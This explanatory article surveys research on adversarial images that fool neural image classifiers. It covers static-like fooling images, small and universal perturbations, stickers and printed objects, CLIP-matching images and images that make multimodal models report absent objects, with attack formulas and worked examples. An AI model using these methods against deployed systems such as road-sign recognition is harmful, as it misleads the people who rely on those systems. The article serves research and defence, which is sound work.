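# Adversarial patterns that make image classifiers misidentify objects

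## How a classifier labels an image, and the kinds of image that fool it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "lion" or "toaster", to identify what it shows. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from example pictures. An adversarial image is one that someone has made or altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Many adversarial images look like ordinary photographs. Others look like television static or patterned wallpaper, and people see no object in them, but a classifier may label one a lion with more than 99% confidence.

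Research on adversarial images for deep neural networks began in December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that altering a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice could change the label a network gave it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits a group led by Battista Biggio with independently finding a similar method the same year, and traces attacks on spam filters, which used simpler classifiers, to 2004. In December 2014, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced fooling images, which are unrecognisable to people but which a classifier confidently labels as objects.

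Adversarial images remain an unsolved problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks are still far easier to fool than human eyesight after ten years of research. In Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models*, the Carnegie Mellon researcher Alex Robey says that progress has flattened, with no significant breakthrough in five years. The article also describes altered images that mislead chatbots that can read both pictures and text.

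### From pixels to scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Digital photographs often store each one in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Image space is the set of all possible images of a given size. For 8-bit images of this size, it contains 256^150,528 images, a number with more than 362,000 digits, and nearly all of them look like static.

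A neural network processes the list in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. The last layer outputs one score for each class. A training procedure sets the weights, without anyone writing rules such as "lions have manes". It runs example images through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that the resulting computation can be hard to interpret.

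Such a network is self-taught in a loose sense, because people supply the examples and training finds the rules. The term covers training on images that people have assigned to classes from a fixed list, one class per image, and training on images with captions, meaning whatever text accompanied them on the internet. The best-known system trained on captions is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in a batch of 32,768 pairs. To use CLIP as a classifier, a person writes a caption for every class, such as "A photo of a lion", and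 labels the image with the class whose caption is most similar to it.

### The datasets and networks

Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, including frogs, trucks and aeroplanes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, which a computer stores as only 3,072 numbers. The best-known version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the labels came largely from crowd-sourcing, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010 and became the standard test of progress in the field.

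AlexNet, from 2012, is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The copy that Nguyen and colleagues attacked ranked a wrong class first for 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network from a family introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Each block of layers in these networks learns a correction to its input. Networks from this family won the 2015 ImageNet contest. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into squares 16 pixels wide and processes them with the design used in language models.

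CLIP can use either a modified ResNet-50 or a vision transformer to process images. Its best version in 2021 labelled 76.2% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. All these networks are old by 2026 standards, but researchers still study them. Salvatore and colleagues tested both ResNet-50 and CLIP.

### What confidence measures

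The scores that leave the last layer can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts them into percentages. For n classes with scores s₁ to sₙ, the confidence in class i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

where exp(s) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 100%.

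Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives confidences of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 changes the confidences to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The order of the classes stays the same, but the top class's confidence rises by about 20 points because the scores are further apart.

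The confidences depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same confidences as 2, 1 and 0, even if the low scores mean the network found little sign of any class. CLIP, for example, multiplies its similarities by a learned factor, capped at 100, before applying softmax. Salvatore and colleagues report that a photograph typically has a similarity of about 0.3 to a vague caption that fits it, such as "an image of a cat", and that white noise has a similarity of about 0.25 to the same captions. If three captions had similarities of 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24 to a patch of noise, a factor of 100 would turn them into scores of 26, 25 and 24, and the first caption would receive a confidence of 66.5%.

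Confidence therefore only compares the listed classes with each other, with no option for "none of these". A digit classifier has to divide its 100% among ten digits even when the image shows a shoe. For this reason, *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) finds it unsurprising that a network assigns a meaningless pattern to some class, but says the high confidence may reveal a real difference from human learning. Softmax can also produce low confidence, since an even spread over 1,000 classes gives each of them 0.1%.

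Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a softmax classifier should spread its confidence almost evenly across its classes when an image belongs to none of them. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST. It gave some digit more than 50% confidence on 98.35% of them, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 92.8%. When they replaced softmax with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, which can all be near zero at once, the error rate fell to 68%. The lack of a "none of these" option therefore explains some of the false recognitions, but not most of them.

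### Gradients, access and limits

The main tool for making adversarial images is the gradient of a class's confidence with respect to the pixels. The gradient is a list with one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the confidence would change if that value rose slightly. If an entry is 0.5, for example, raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the confidence by about half a percentage point. If an entry is negative, the attacker lowers the pixel value to raise the confidence. Training uses the same mathematics to change the classifier's weights, which an attacker leaves fixed.

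Computing the gradient exactly requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. NIST distinguishes two kinds of black-box attack. In one, the attacker receives confidence scores and can use them to estimate the gradient by trial. In the other, which is harder, the attacker receives only the final label. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers still rely on white-box attacks to test defences, because the worst case is an attacker with full access.

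Attackers can also avoid most or all of the queries by making an adversarial image on their own network and trying it on the target. Many such images transfer, meaning that they fool a second classifier as well. In Szegedy and colleagues' first experiments, altered MNIST digits made for one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% in another with fewer neurons, while stronger random noise caused no errors there. Images also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues added that different networks often agree on the same wrong class, which is hard to explain if each network has its own accidental flaws.

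A perturbation is a change added to the pixels of an existing photograph. Its size must be limited, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The usual rule caps the change to each pixel value separately. Salvatore and colleagues call 8/255 the most common cap for CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so this cap lets each value change by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. Some studies instead cap the combined size of all the changes.

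A cap of 8/255 limits the change to each pixel value, but an attacker can change every value by that much at once. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for a simple classifier that adds up weighted pixel values, the possible effect on a score grows with the number of values, even though no single change gets larger.

Researchers measure resistance to such attacks by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a stated limit. Salvatore and colleagues tested one standard network that correctly labelled 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images but had a robust accuracy of 0% at a limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because researchers may later find a stronger attack.

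### Kinds of adversarial image

The small perturbations of 2013 worked on one photograph at a time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single perturbations that change the label of most photographs. Other researchers stopped trying to hide the change and designed patterns that still work after being printed and photographed. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that fools classifiers in almost any scene. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed objects with surface colours that mislead classifiers. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a road-sign classifier label it as the sign the attackers had chosen in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving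 vehicle.

| Kind | What people see | What the classifier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling image | Static, or a regular pattern with no recognisable object | A specific object, such as a lion, with over 99% confidence (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Small perturbation | An ordinary photograph, apparently unchanged | A different object: AlexNet labelled a varied set of altered photographs "ostrich" (Szegedy and colleagues) |
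| Universal perturbation | An ordinary photograph, almost unchanged | A changed label for about 78% to 94% of photographs, depending on the network (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) |
| Adversarial patch | A banana on a table with a colourful sticker beside it | A toaster, at 99% confidence; without the sticker, a banana at 97% (Brown and colleagues) |
| Object made or printed to mislead | A toy turtle with an odd pattern on it | A rifle in 82 of 100 photographs (Athalye and colleagues) |

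Unlike the other examples in the table, a fooling image such as a patch of static has no correct label on the classifier's list, so the classifier's mistake is to be confident in any label. The altered photograph, the banana and the turtle each have a correct label on the list, but the classifier chooses another one. A limit such as 8/255 also does not apply to fooling images, because there is no original photograph from which to measure the change.

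### Three views of the cause

Most of the debate about why classifiers recognise objects in abstract patterns concerns three explanations. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues favoured the view that classifiers learn to tell the listed classes apart without learning what real images look like, so they are overconfident on images unlike their training data. A second view is that the patterns contain real evidence for the class. It draws support from *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), in which averaging perturbations from several networks brought out shapes that people could recognise as a frog. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that the set of images a classifier confidently assigns to any one class fills nearly all of image space, so every image lies close to every class.

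## How abstract patterns that pass for objects are made

To make a fooling image, a researcher searches for an image that a trained classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class. Most of these searches start from noise or a blank image and change it in many small steps to raise the classifier's confidence. How easily they succeed is evidence about why classifiers can be fooled. If a simple search can find static that is classified as a lion for almost any network, such images are probably plentiful.

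### Evolution with one champion per class

Nguyen and colleagues made most of their images with an evolutionary algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate images, makes randomly altered copies, and retains the copies that raise the network's confidence in a class. The search uses only the network's outputs, so it is a black-box attack.

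A simple evolutionary algorithm would need a separate run for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues instead used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which works on all the classes at once. It stores the best image found so far for every class, known as the champion, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the stored images at random.
2. Copy it and change the copy at random.
3. Run the copy through the network, which gives a confidence for every class.
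4. Wherever the copy has a higher confidence than a class's champion, make it the new champion of that class.

Suppose the champion for "baseball" has a confidence of 30% and the champion for "ping-pong ball" has 12%. An altered copy of the baseball image receives 25% for "baseball" and 20% for "ping-pong ball". The copy scores lower than the original for "baseball" but becomes the new champion for "ping-pong ball", and later changes can raise its confidence for that class. Images can spread between classes this way, and closely related classes often ended up with similar images. In one run, a single type of pattern received high confidence for three kinds of lizard.

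### Two ways of encoding an image

The search also needs a way to store an image so that random changes can act on it. The simpler way is direct encoding, which stores every pixel separately. Each ImageNet candidate had 256 by 256 pixels with three numbers each, for hue, saturation and brightness, or 196,608 numbers in total, all starting at random values. At first, each number had a 10% chance of changing whenever the algorithm altered an image, so a typical copy differed from its parent in about 19,700 numbers. The chance halved every 1,000 generations, or rounds of new images, so by generation 10,000 a typical copy differed in only about 19 numbers. Neighbouring pixels change independently under direct encoding, so the results look like static.

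The other way is indirect encoding, which stores a rule for drawing the image. Nguyen and colleagues used a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network once for every pixel draws the image.

The neurons in a CPPN use functions that produce regular shapes, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian and the sine. If brightness follows the Gaussian exp(−x²), with x = 0 at the centre of the image, then pixels at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5 both have a brightness of 0.78, and the picture is symmetrical from left to right. If brightness follows sin(10y), it rises and falls repeatedly from top to bottom, producing horizontal stripes. Adding the two functions gives stripes that darken towards the left and right edges.

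Evolution can change a CPPN's weights, its functions and the connections between its neurons. The networks start with no neurons between input and output and gain them over time, so the first images are simple. Changing one weight can alter the whole image, whereas one change under direct encoding would affect only one number in one pixel.

CPPNs can also draw things that people recognise. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, used 9,758 images that visitors published there between 2008 and about 2016. AlexNet's top label for a Picbreeder image was often related to the name its maker had given it. Nguyen and colleagues had therefore hoped that their own search would produce recognisable objects.

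### What the 2014 searches found

The first experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network that misread only 0.94% of MNIST test digits. With direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce static for each of the ten digits that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPN images reached 99.99% confidence after only a few generations. They contained more strokes and bars than the static, but people could not read them as digits either.

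The MNIST network may have been easy to fool because MNIST is small, in which case a network trained on more varied images would be harder to fool. AlexNet's results with direct encoding seemed to partly support this, since its median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. But for 45 classes, the search still produced static images that AlexNet assigned to those classes with at least 99% confidence.

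CPPN images did far better, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real ImageNet test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. Its confidence therefore did not indicate that the CPPN images were unusual. Some of these images shared a visible feature with their class, such as the red stitching on white in the "baseball" image, but Nguyen and colleagues judged that people would not guess the label without being told. They also entered some of them in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, where the images won an award.

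Dog and cat classes were the hardest to imitate. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. ImageNet has many breeds of dog and cat, so the network was trained on more images of these animals and may have learned them better. Softmax may also be responsible, because it splits confidence between classes, and an image that raises the score for "Japanese spaniel" tends to raise the score for "Blenheim spaniel" too.

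The researchers also tried to fool three networks at once by maximising their average confidence. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. But two of the networks had very similar designs, so this was a weaker test than three unrelated networks would have been.

### Following the gradient from a near-blank image

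Nguyen and colleagues' third method was a white-box attack that used the gradient. They began with the average of the ImageNet photographs, a nearly featureless image, and added very faint noise. They then moved all the pixel values slightly along the gradient of AlexNet's confidence in the chosen class, and repeated this until the confidence reached 99.99%. In symbols, each step is

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the confidence

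The results were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from both the evolved static and the CPPN patterns. Different starting noise led to different images for the same class.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had already used this method in 2013 to show what a network had learned about each class. They added a penalty that limited how far pixel values could stray, and their images contained recognisable parts such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. When Nguyen and colleagues moved every pixel value 1% of the way back to the average at each step, the images became more recognisable and the average confidence for their example classes fell slightly, to 98.6%. Blurring the image at every step made some pictures clearer still, but many classes then never reached 99% confidence. The same network can therefore give high confidence both to patterns resembling noise and to images with recognisable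 parts, and the rules of the search affect which kind the search finds.

### Plain colours with a few altered pixels

Fooling images may work only because they contain traces of the real object, such as the stitching on the "baseball" image. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) tested this in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* using sparse fooling images, which are a single flat colour except for a few altered pixels.

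They chose the pixels with differential evolution, which keeps a set of candidate solutions, each listing the positions and colours of the altered pixels. To make a new candidate, the algorithm takes three others at random, a, b and c, and computes

new candidate = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

If the horizontal positions of a pixel in the three candidates are 10, 20 and 14, the new position is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13. The new candidate replaces an old one if its confidence is higher. With 500 candidates and 3,000 rounds, the search tries about 1.5 million images to make one fooling image.

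Kumano and colleagues also proved when such images must exist for simple classifiers. Take a classifier with two classes that computes each score by adding up weighted pixel values. Let dᵢ be the weight of pixel i for the target class minus its weight for the other class. On a black background, every pixel has a value of 0 and contributes nothing. If the attacker turns k pixels fully white, with a value of 255, the target class's confidence reaches M when

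255 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) ≥ ln(M / (1 − M))

where ln is the natural logarithm and the k pixels are those with the largest differences. For a confidence of 90%, the right-hand side is about 2.2, so five pixels are enough if their differences average 0.0017. For 99%, it is about 4.6. The left-hand side grows with every useful pixel, but the right-hand side rises slowly as the attacker demands more confidence. Kumano and colleagues argue that almost all such classifiers meet the condition, because a classifier must weight some pixels differently in order to tell its classes apart.

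The proof does not cover deep networks with many classes, so the researchers tested some directly. VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, gave a plain black image a confidence of 0% for "plane". After the search changed five of the image's 1,024 pixels, the confidence was 99%. Changing five pixels of a black image was enough to produce an average confidence of 99% in all ten classes. This copy of VGG16 was fairly weak, with 80% accuracy on ordinary test images.

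The search's success depended heavily on the background colour. On blue, it could not raise VGG16's confidence in "car" above 0% even with 125 altered pixels. A second, white-box method did produce blue images that the network classified as cars. It adjusted the image until the network's internal activity resembled its activity for a photograph of a car, without fixing the number of altered pixels in advance. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from the search method, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no fooling image exists.

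Near VGG16's output, the sparse images produced activity close to that of real photographs of the same class. Kumano and colleagues attribute part of the problem to max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps only the largest value in each small area. This preserves the presence of a feature but discards some information about its location. Of the four small networks they compared, the one with max pooling was the easiest to fool.

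ImageNet was much harder. Nearly all the five-pixel images failed to fool ResNet-50, though this search ran for only 500 rounds. Dogs and cats were again among the most resistant classes. A search with 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds found a grey image with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 labelled a centipede with 91% confidence.

### The 2025 re-run

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the 2014 experiments on AlexNet and extended them to ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They measured the length of a search in queries, meaning images run through the classifier. The original CPPN search made 400 images in each of 5,000 generations, or 2 million images across 1,000 classes, which is 2,000 queries per class. The direct search ran for 20,000 generations, or 8,000 queries per class. In a second set of runs, the researchers made 1,000 images in each of 50,000 generations, or 50,000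 queries per class. They also added their own method, SPOOF, with the same number of queries. The table shows the median confidence over all 1,000 classes.

| Method | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CPPN | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
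| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

With the original budgets, the re-run's AlexNet results are close to those of 2014, which supports the earlier work. Direct encoding had looked weak because it was given too few queries. With 50,000 queries per class, the median confidence for its static-like images on AlexNet rose from 25.89% to 99.91%, slightly above the CPPN result. Direct encoding has nearly 200,000 numbers to adjust and changes thousands of them at once early in the search, so helpful and harmful changes probably often cancel out. A CPPN has far fewer parts and produces large, regular shapes from the start, so it makes faster progress with few queries.

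Some networks are clearly easier to fool than others with the same method, so the budget does not explain everything. ViT-B/16 gave evolved static a median confidence of 95.08% even with the smaller budget, while ResNet-50 stayed below 80% with the larger one.

### SPOOF, one pixel value at a time

SPOOF is simpler than evolution because it modifies a single image per class instead of a population. It starts with a black image. In each trial, it picks a random pixel and sets its red, green or blue value to a random level. It keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises and undoes it otherwise.

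Suppose SPOOF's target class is "bubble" and the classifier gives the black image a confidence of 0.10%. The first trial adds red to a pixel near a corner. The confidence falls to 0.09%, so SPOOF turns the pixel black again. The second trial adds blue to a pixel near the centre. The confidence rises to 0.12%, so SPOOF keeps the blue dot. The third trial adds green to another pixel while the blue dot is in place. The confidence is now 0.11%, higher than for the black image but lower than the current best, so SPOOF removes the green. SPOOF runs 50,000 of these trials for each class.

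| Classifier | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes fooled | Pixels changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

The image has 50,176 pixels, so 3.62% is about 1,800 of them and 1.25% is about 630. The rest of the image is black. The share of classes fooled includes images that were misclassified with modest confidence. For example, direct encoding with the smaller budget fooled ResNet-50 on 81.34% of classes, with a median confidence of 28.67%.

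The median is the confidence reached for the class in the middle of the ranking, while the mean also reflects how low confidence was where the search failed. If seven classes out of ten reach 97% and the other three reach 10%, the median is 97% but the mean is 70.9%. SPOOF's results on AlexNet have this pattern, with very high confidence for most classes and much lower confidence for a minority. Direct encoding with the smaller budget had the opposite pattern on AlexNet, with a mean of 37.83% and a median of 25.89%, because a minority of classes did well.

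Gupta and colleagues describe SPOOF as matching or beating the older methods with much less computation. The median confidences for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 support this. On AlexNet, however, direct encoding with the same number of queries fooled 99.14% of classes, against 89.12% for SPOOF, with a mean confidence of 93.76%, against 75.42%. SPOOF was still much faster. On AlexNet, it took 12 minutes, while direct encoding with the larger budget took 1.92 hours and the larger CPPN search took 73.8 hours.

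SPOOF never accepts a change that lowers the confidence, so it would get stuck if no single change could help. On ViT-B/16 it still succeeded for all 1,000 classes, so each class could be reached from a black image through small improvements. The median confidence passed 95% after about 13,700 queries. ViT-B/16 has no max pooling, so max pooling cannot be the general cause of the problem, even if it made Kumano and colleagues' small network easier to fool.

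The search took somewhat longer when it started from a white image than from a black one. Starting from random noise gave the worst results, especially against ResNet-50. On MNIST, SPOOF needed about 500 queries to raise LeNet's confidence to 99.68%, but it changed 21.08% of the pixels.

ViT-B/16, which Gupta and colleagues call arguably the state of the art, dates from 2020 and by late 2025 was no longer representative of the best image-recognition systems. Their results still show that replacing convolutions with a transformer did not remove the problem.

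### Starting from a photograph and moving away

A fooling image can also begin as an ordinary photograph that the classifier labels correctly. Small-perturbation methods usually require the image to stay close to the original while its label changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses this rule, requiring the image to differ from the original by at least a set distance while keeping the same label.

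Each step changes the image along the gradient, in the direction that supports the original label. If the image is still too close to the photograph, the algorithm moves it out to the required distance. After 60 steps on CIFAR-10, the change could be as large as the content of the photograph itself. The object had become coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label with nearly 100% confidence.

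The noise may still contain traces of the original photograph. When Borji gave the most heavily changed CIFAR-10 images to a second network with a different design, it assigned the original label to 48.5% of them, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. With random noise of the same size instead, the figure was about 15%, so the adversarial changes left more of the object recognizable to the second network than random noise did. The evidence was weaker for ImageNet photographs, where a second network assigned the original label to only about 10% of the images, and to none after larger changes.

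### One image for many captions

The searches described so far aim for high confidence in one class. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) instead made single images that CLIP, a model that compares images with captions, rates as a good match for many unrelated captions. They called the images CLIPMasterPrints, after synthetic fingerprints that match many people's fingers.

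CLIP compares lists of numbers, called embeddings, by how closely they point in the same direction. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. To make a CLIPMasterPrint, the search repeatedly finds the caption least similar to the current image and changes the image to raise that similarity. Working on the weakest match prevents the search from doing very well on a few captions while ignoring the others.

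Freiberger and colleagues tried three versions of the search:

- The first started with random pixels and followed the gradient for 1,000 steps, producing an unrecognisable image.
- The second was a black-box search. Instead of changing pixels directly, it adjusted 7,056 numbers that part of the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a picture. It tried about 31 pictures in each of 18,000 rounds.
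- The third started with an existing image and let each pixel value change by at most 15 out of 255, so the result still looked much like the original. Limits of 10 or less worked poorly.

The first test used the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. Each real artwork had a similarity between 0.27 and 0.33 to its own title. The image made from random pixels had a similarity of 0.54 or 0.55 to all ten. The black-box image scored 0.32 to 0.38 and the altered picture 0.45 to 0.49. The image made from random pixels had a similarity of only 0.24 to the caption "Random noise image", so CLIP did not simply treat it as noise.

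The researchers then made images aimed at 25 ImageNet classes. The one that began as random pixels was more similar to the class captions than 99.92% of the real test photographs of those classes. It also scored higher than 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, which the search had not targeted. Freiberger and colleagues suggest this is because many ImageNet classes are related in meaning. An image aimed at all 1,000 classes still scored as high as or higher than most real photographs.

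CLIPMasterPrints cause more trouble for image search than for classification. If one were equally similar to the captions of ten artworks, softmax would give each caption a confidence of only 10%. An image search instead ranks many images against one caption, so a single CLIPMasterPrint in the collection could come first in searches for all ten artworks.

The proposed cause is the modality gap, a separation between CLIP's embeddings of images and its embeddings of captions. Even when a photograph and a caption match well, the similarity between their embeddings is far below the maximum of 1. An unusual image can therefore have a higher similarity to many captions than any real photograph has.

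To test this explanation, Freiberger and colleagues moved all image embeddings towards the captions and all caption embeddings towards the images, each by a quarter of the distance between the two groups' averages. The image that had beaten 99.92% of real photographs then beat only 3.2%, but a new image they made for the adjusted model beat 63.2%. The modality gap therefore appears to contribute to the weakness. The adjustment closed only about half of the gap, so the new image may have succeeded because of the remaining half or for some other reason.

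BLIP and SigLIP, two later models trained in related ways, were also vulnerable. A version of CLIP that used a ResNet to process images seemed somewhat more resistant, but the CLIPMasterPrints made for it still scored about as well as real photographs.

### Large multimodal models

As of December 2026, no study published that year appears to have tested whether large multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, report objects in abstract fooling images. The results for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 may not carry over, because a multimodal model can answer that an image is only noise, while a fixed list of ImageNet classes doesn't include that option.

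In the closest experiment from 2026, which used CPPN images for a different purpose, Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with multimodal models in place of human visitors. In each session, a model chose which of 15 images to breed from at each step until the 20th generation, then published one image with a title. When the researchers gave the models a larger set of personalities, more "nondescript, noisy, and potentially adversarial images" spread through the collection. The models may have been responding to something in these patterns that people do not see, but the experiment did not measure whether the models' titles were wrong.

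*GHOST* (2025) tested false recognition directly, with natural-looking images. It used an image generator to add subtle cues that lead a multimodal model to report an absent object, such as a knife. In 89% of responses, people agreed that the object was not there. Images made to fool Qwen2.5-VL also caused OpenAI's GPT-4o to report the absent object 66.5% of the time. Multimodal models can therefore share false recognitions of specific objects, at least in realistic scenes.

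## Patterns added to photographs and placed on objects

Unlike a fooling image, a photograph of a banana contains a real object that competes with the pattern, so an attacker who wants the label "toaster" has to make that class score higher than "banana". The attacker can do this without hiding the banana or weakening the evidence for it. Suppose a classifier with only these two classes gives the photograph scores of 10 for "banana" and 2 for "toaster", which softmax turns into 99.97% confidence in "banana". If a pattern in the corner raises the "toaster" score to 15 and leaves the "banana" score at 10, the confidence in "toaster" becomes 99.3%.

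### The fast gradient sign method

The quickest way to make a small perturbation takes a single step along a gradient. The attacker usually works with the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a softmax classifier, the loss J(x, y) of an image x with the correct label y is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in y. It is 0.01 when that confidence is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%, so the attacker tries to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the formula

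adversarial image = x + ε × sign(gradient of J(x, y))

where ε is the cap on the change to each pixel value. The sign is +1 where the gradient entry is positive and −1 where it is negative.

If three pixel values are 120, 64 and 200, their gradient entries are 0.03, −0.002 and 0.0005, and the cap is 8, the new values are 128, 56 and 208. The third value has one-sixtieth of the first one's effect on the loss but changes just as much, because the cap applies to each value separately and the attacker gains nothing by changing a value by less than the cap. Each change has very little effect, but the effects add up over the whole image.

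Changing the pixels in a photograph of a panda by about one brightness level out of 255 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a 2014 ImageNet network, gave it. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues changed pixels by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which left the digits easy for people to read. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

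### Projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the loss accurately only near the image where the attacker computes it. A stronger attack therefore takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced a simple version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it under the name projected gradient descent:

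next image = P(current image + α × sign(gradient of J at the current image))

Here α is the size of one step, and P is the projection, which moves any pixel value past the cap back to the nearest allowed value. With a cap of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 120 and whose gradient stays positive goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient turns negative after the second step, the value goes back from 124 to 122, a correction that the single-step method cannot make. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label instead moves the pixel values in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.

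Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs using the Inception v3 network. The single-step attack roughly halved the network's accuracy with each pixel's change capped at 2, but raising the cap to as much as 32 did little more. A repeated attack that aimed for the class the network ranked least likely caused errors on most photographs even at small caps.

Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly equal, but the resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random ones. A single photograph therefore has many adversarial versions of similar strength, and finding one does not depend on a lucky starting point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much worse errors.

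### One perturbation for most photographs

These attacks compute a new perturbation for each photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead built up a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs, about ten per class.

The algorithm starts with a blank pattern, adds it to a photograph and checks the label. If the label has changed, the algorithm moves on to the next photograph without altering the pattern. If not, it finds the smallest further change that would push this photograph into another class and adds that change to the pattern. It then trims the pattern back to the limit, which was 10 out of 255 per pixel value in one set of experiments, before moving on. A change made for one photograph can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm goes through the whole set several times, until the pattern changes a chosen share of the labels.

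The finished patterns worked just as well on 50,000 photographs that weren't used to make them. VGG-F, a small convolutional network, was the easiest of the six networks to fool, with its label changing for 93.7% of these photographs, and VGG-19 was the hardest. Even a pattern built from 500 photographs, one for every two classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. These rates include changes from one wrong label to another.

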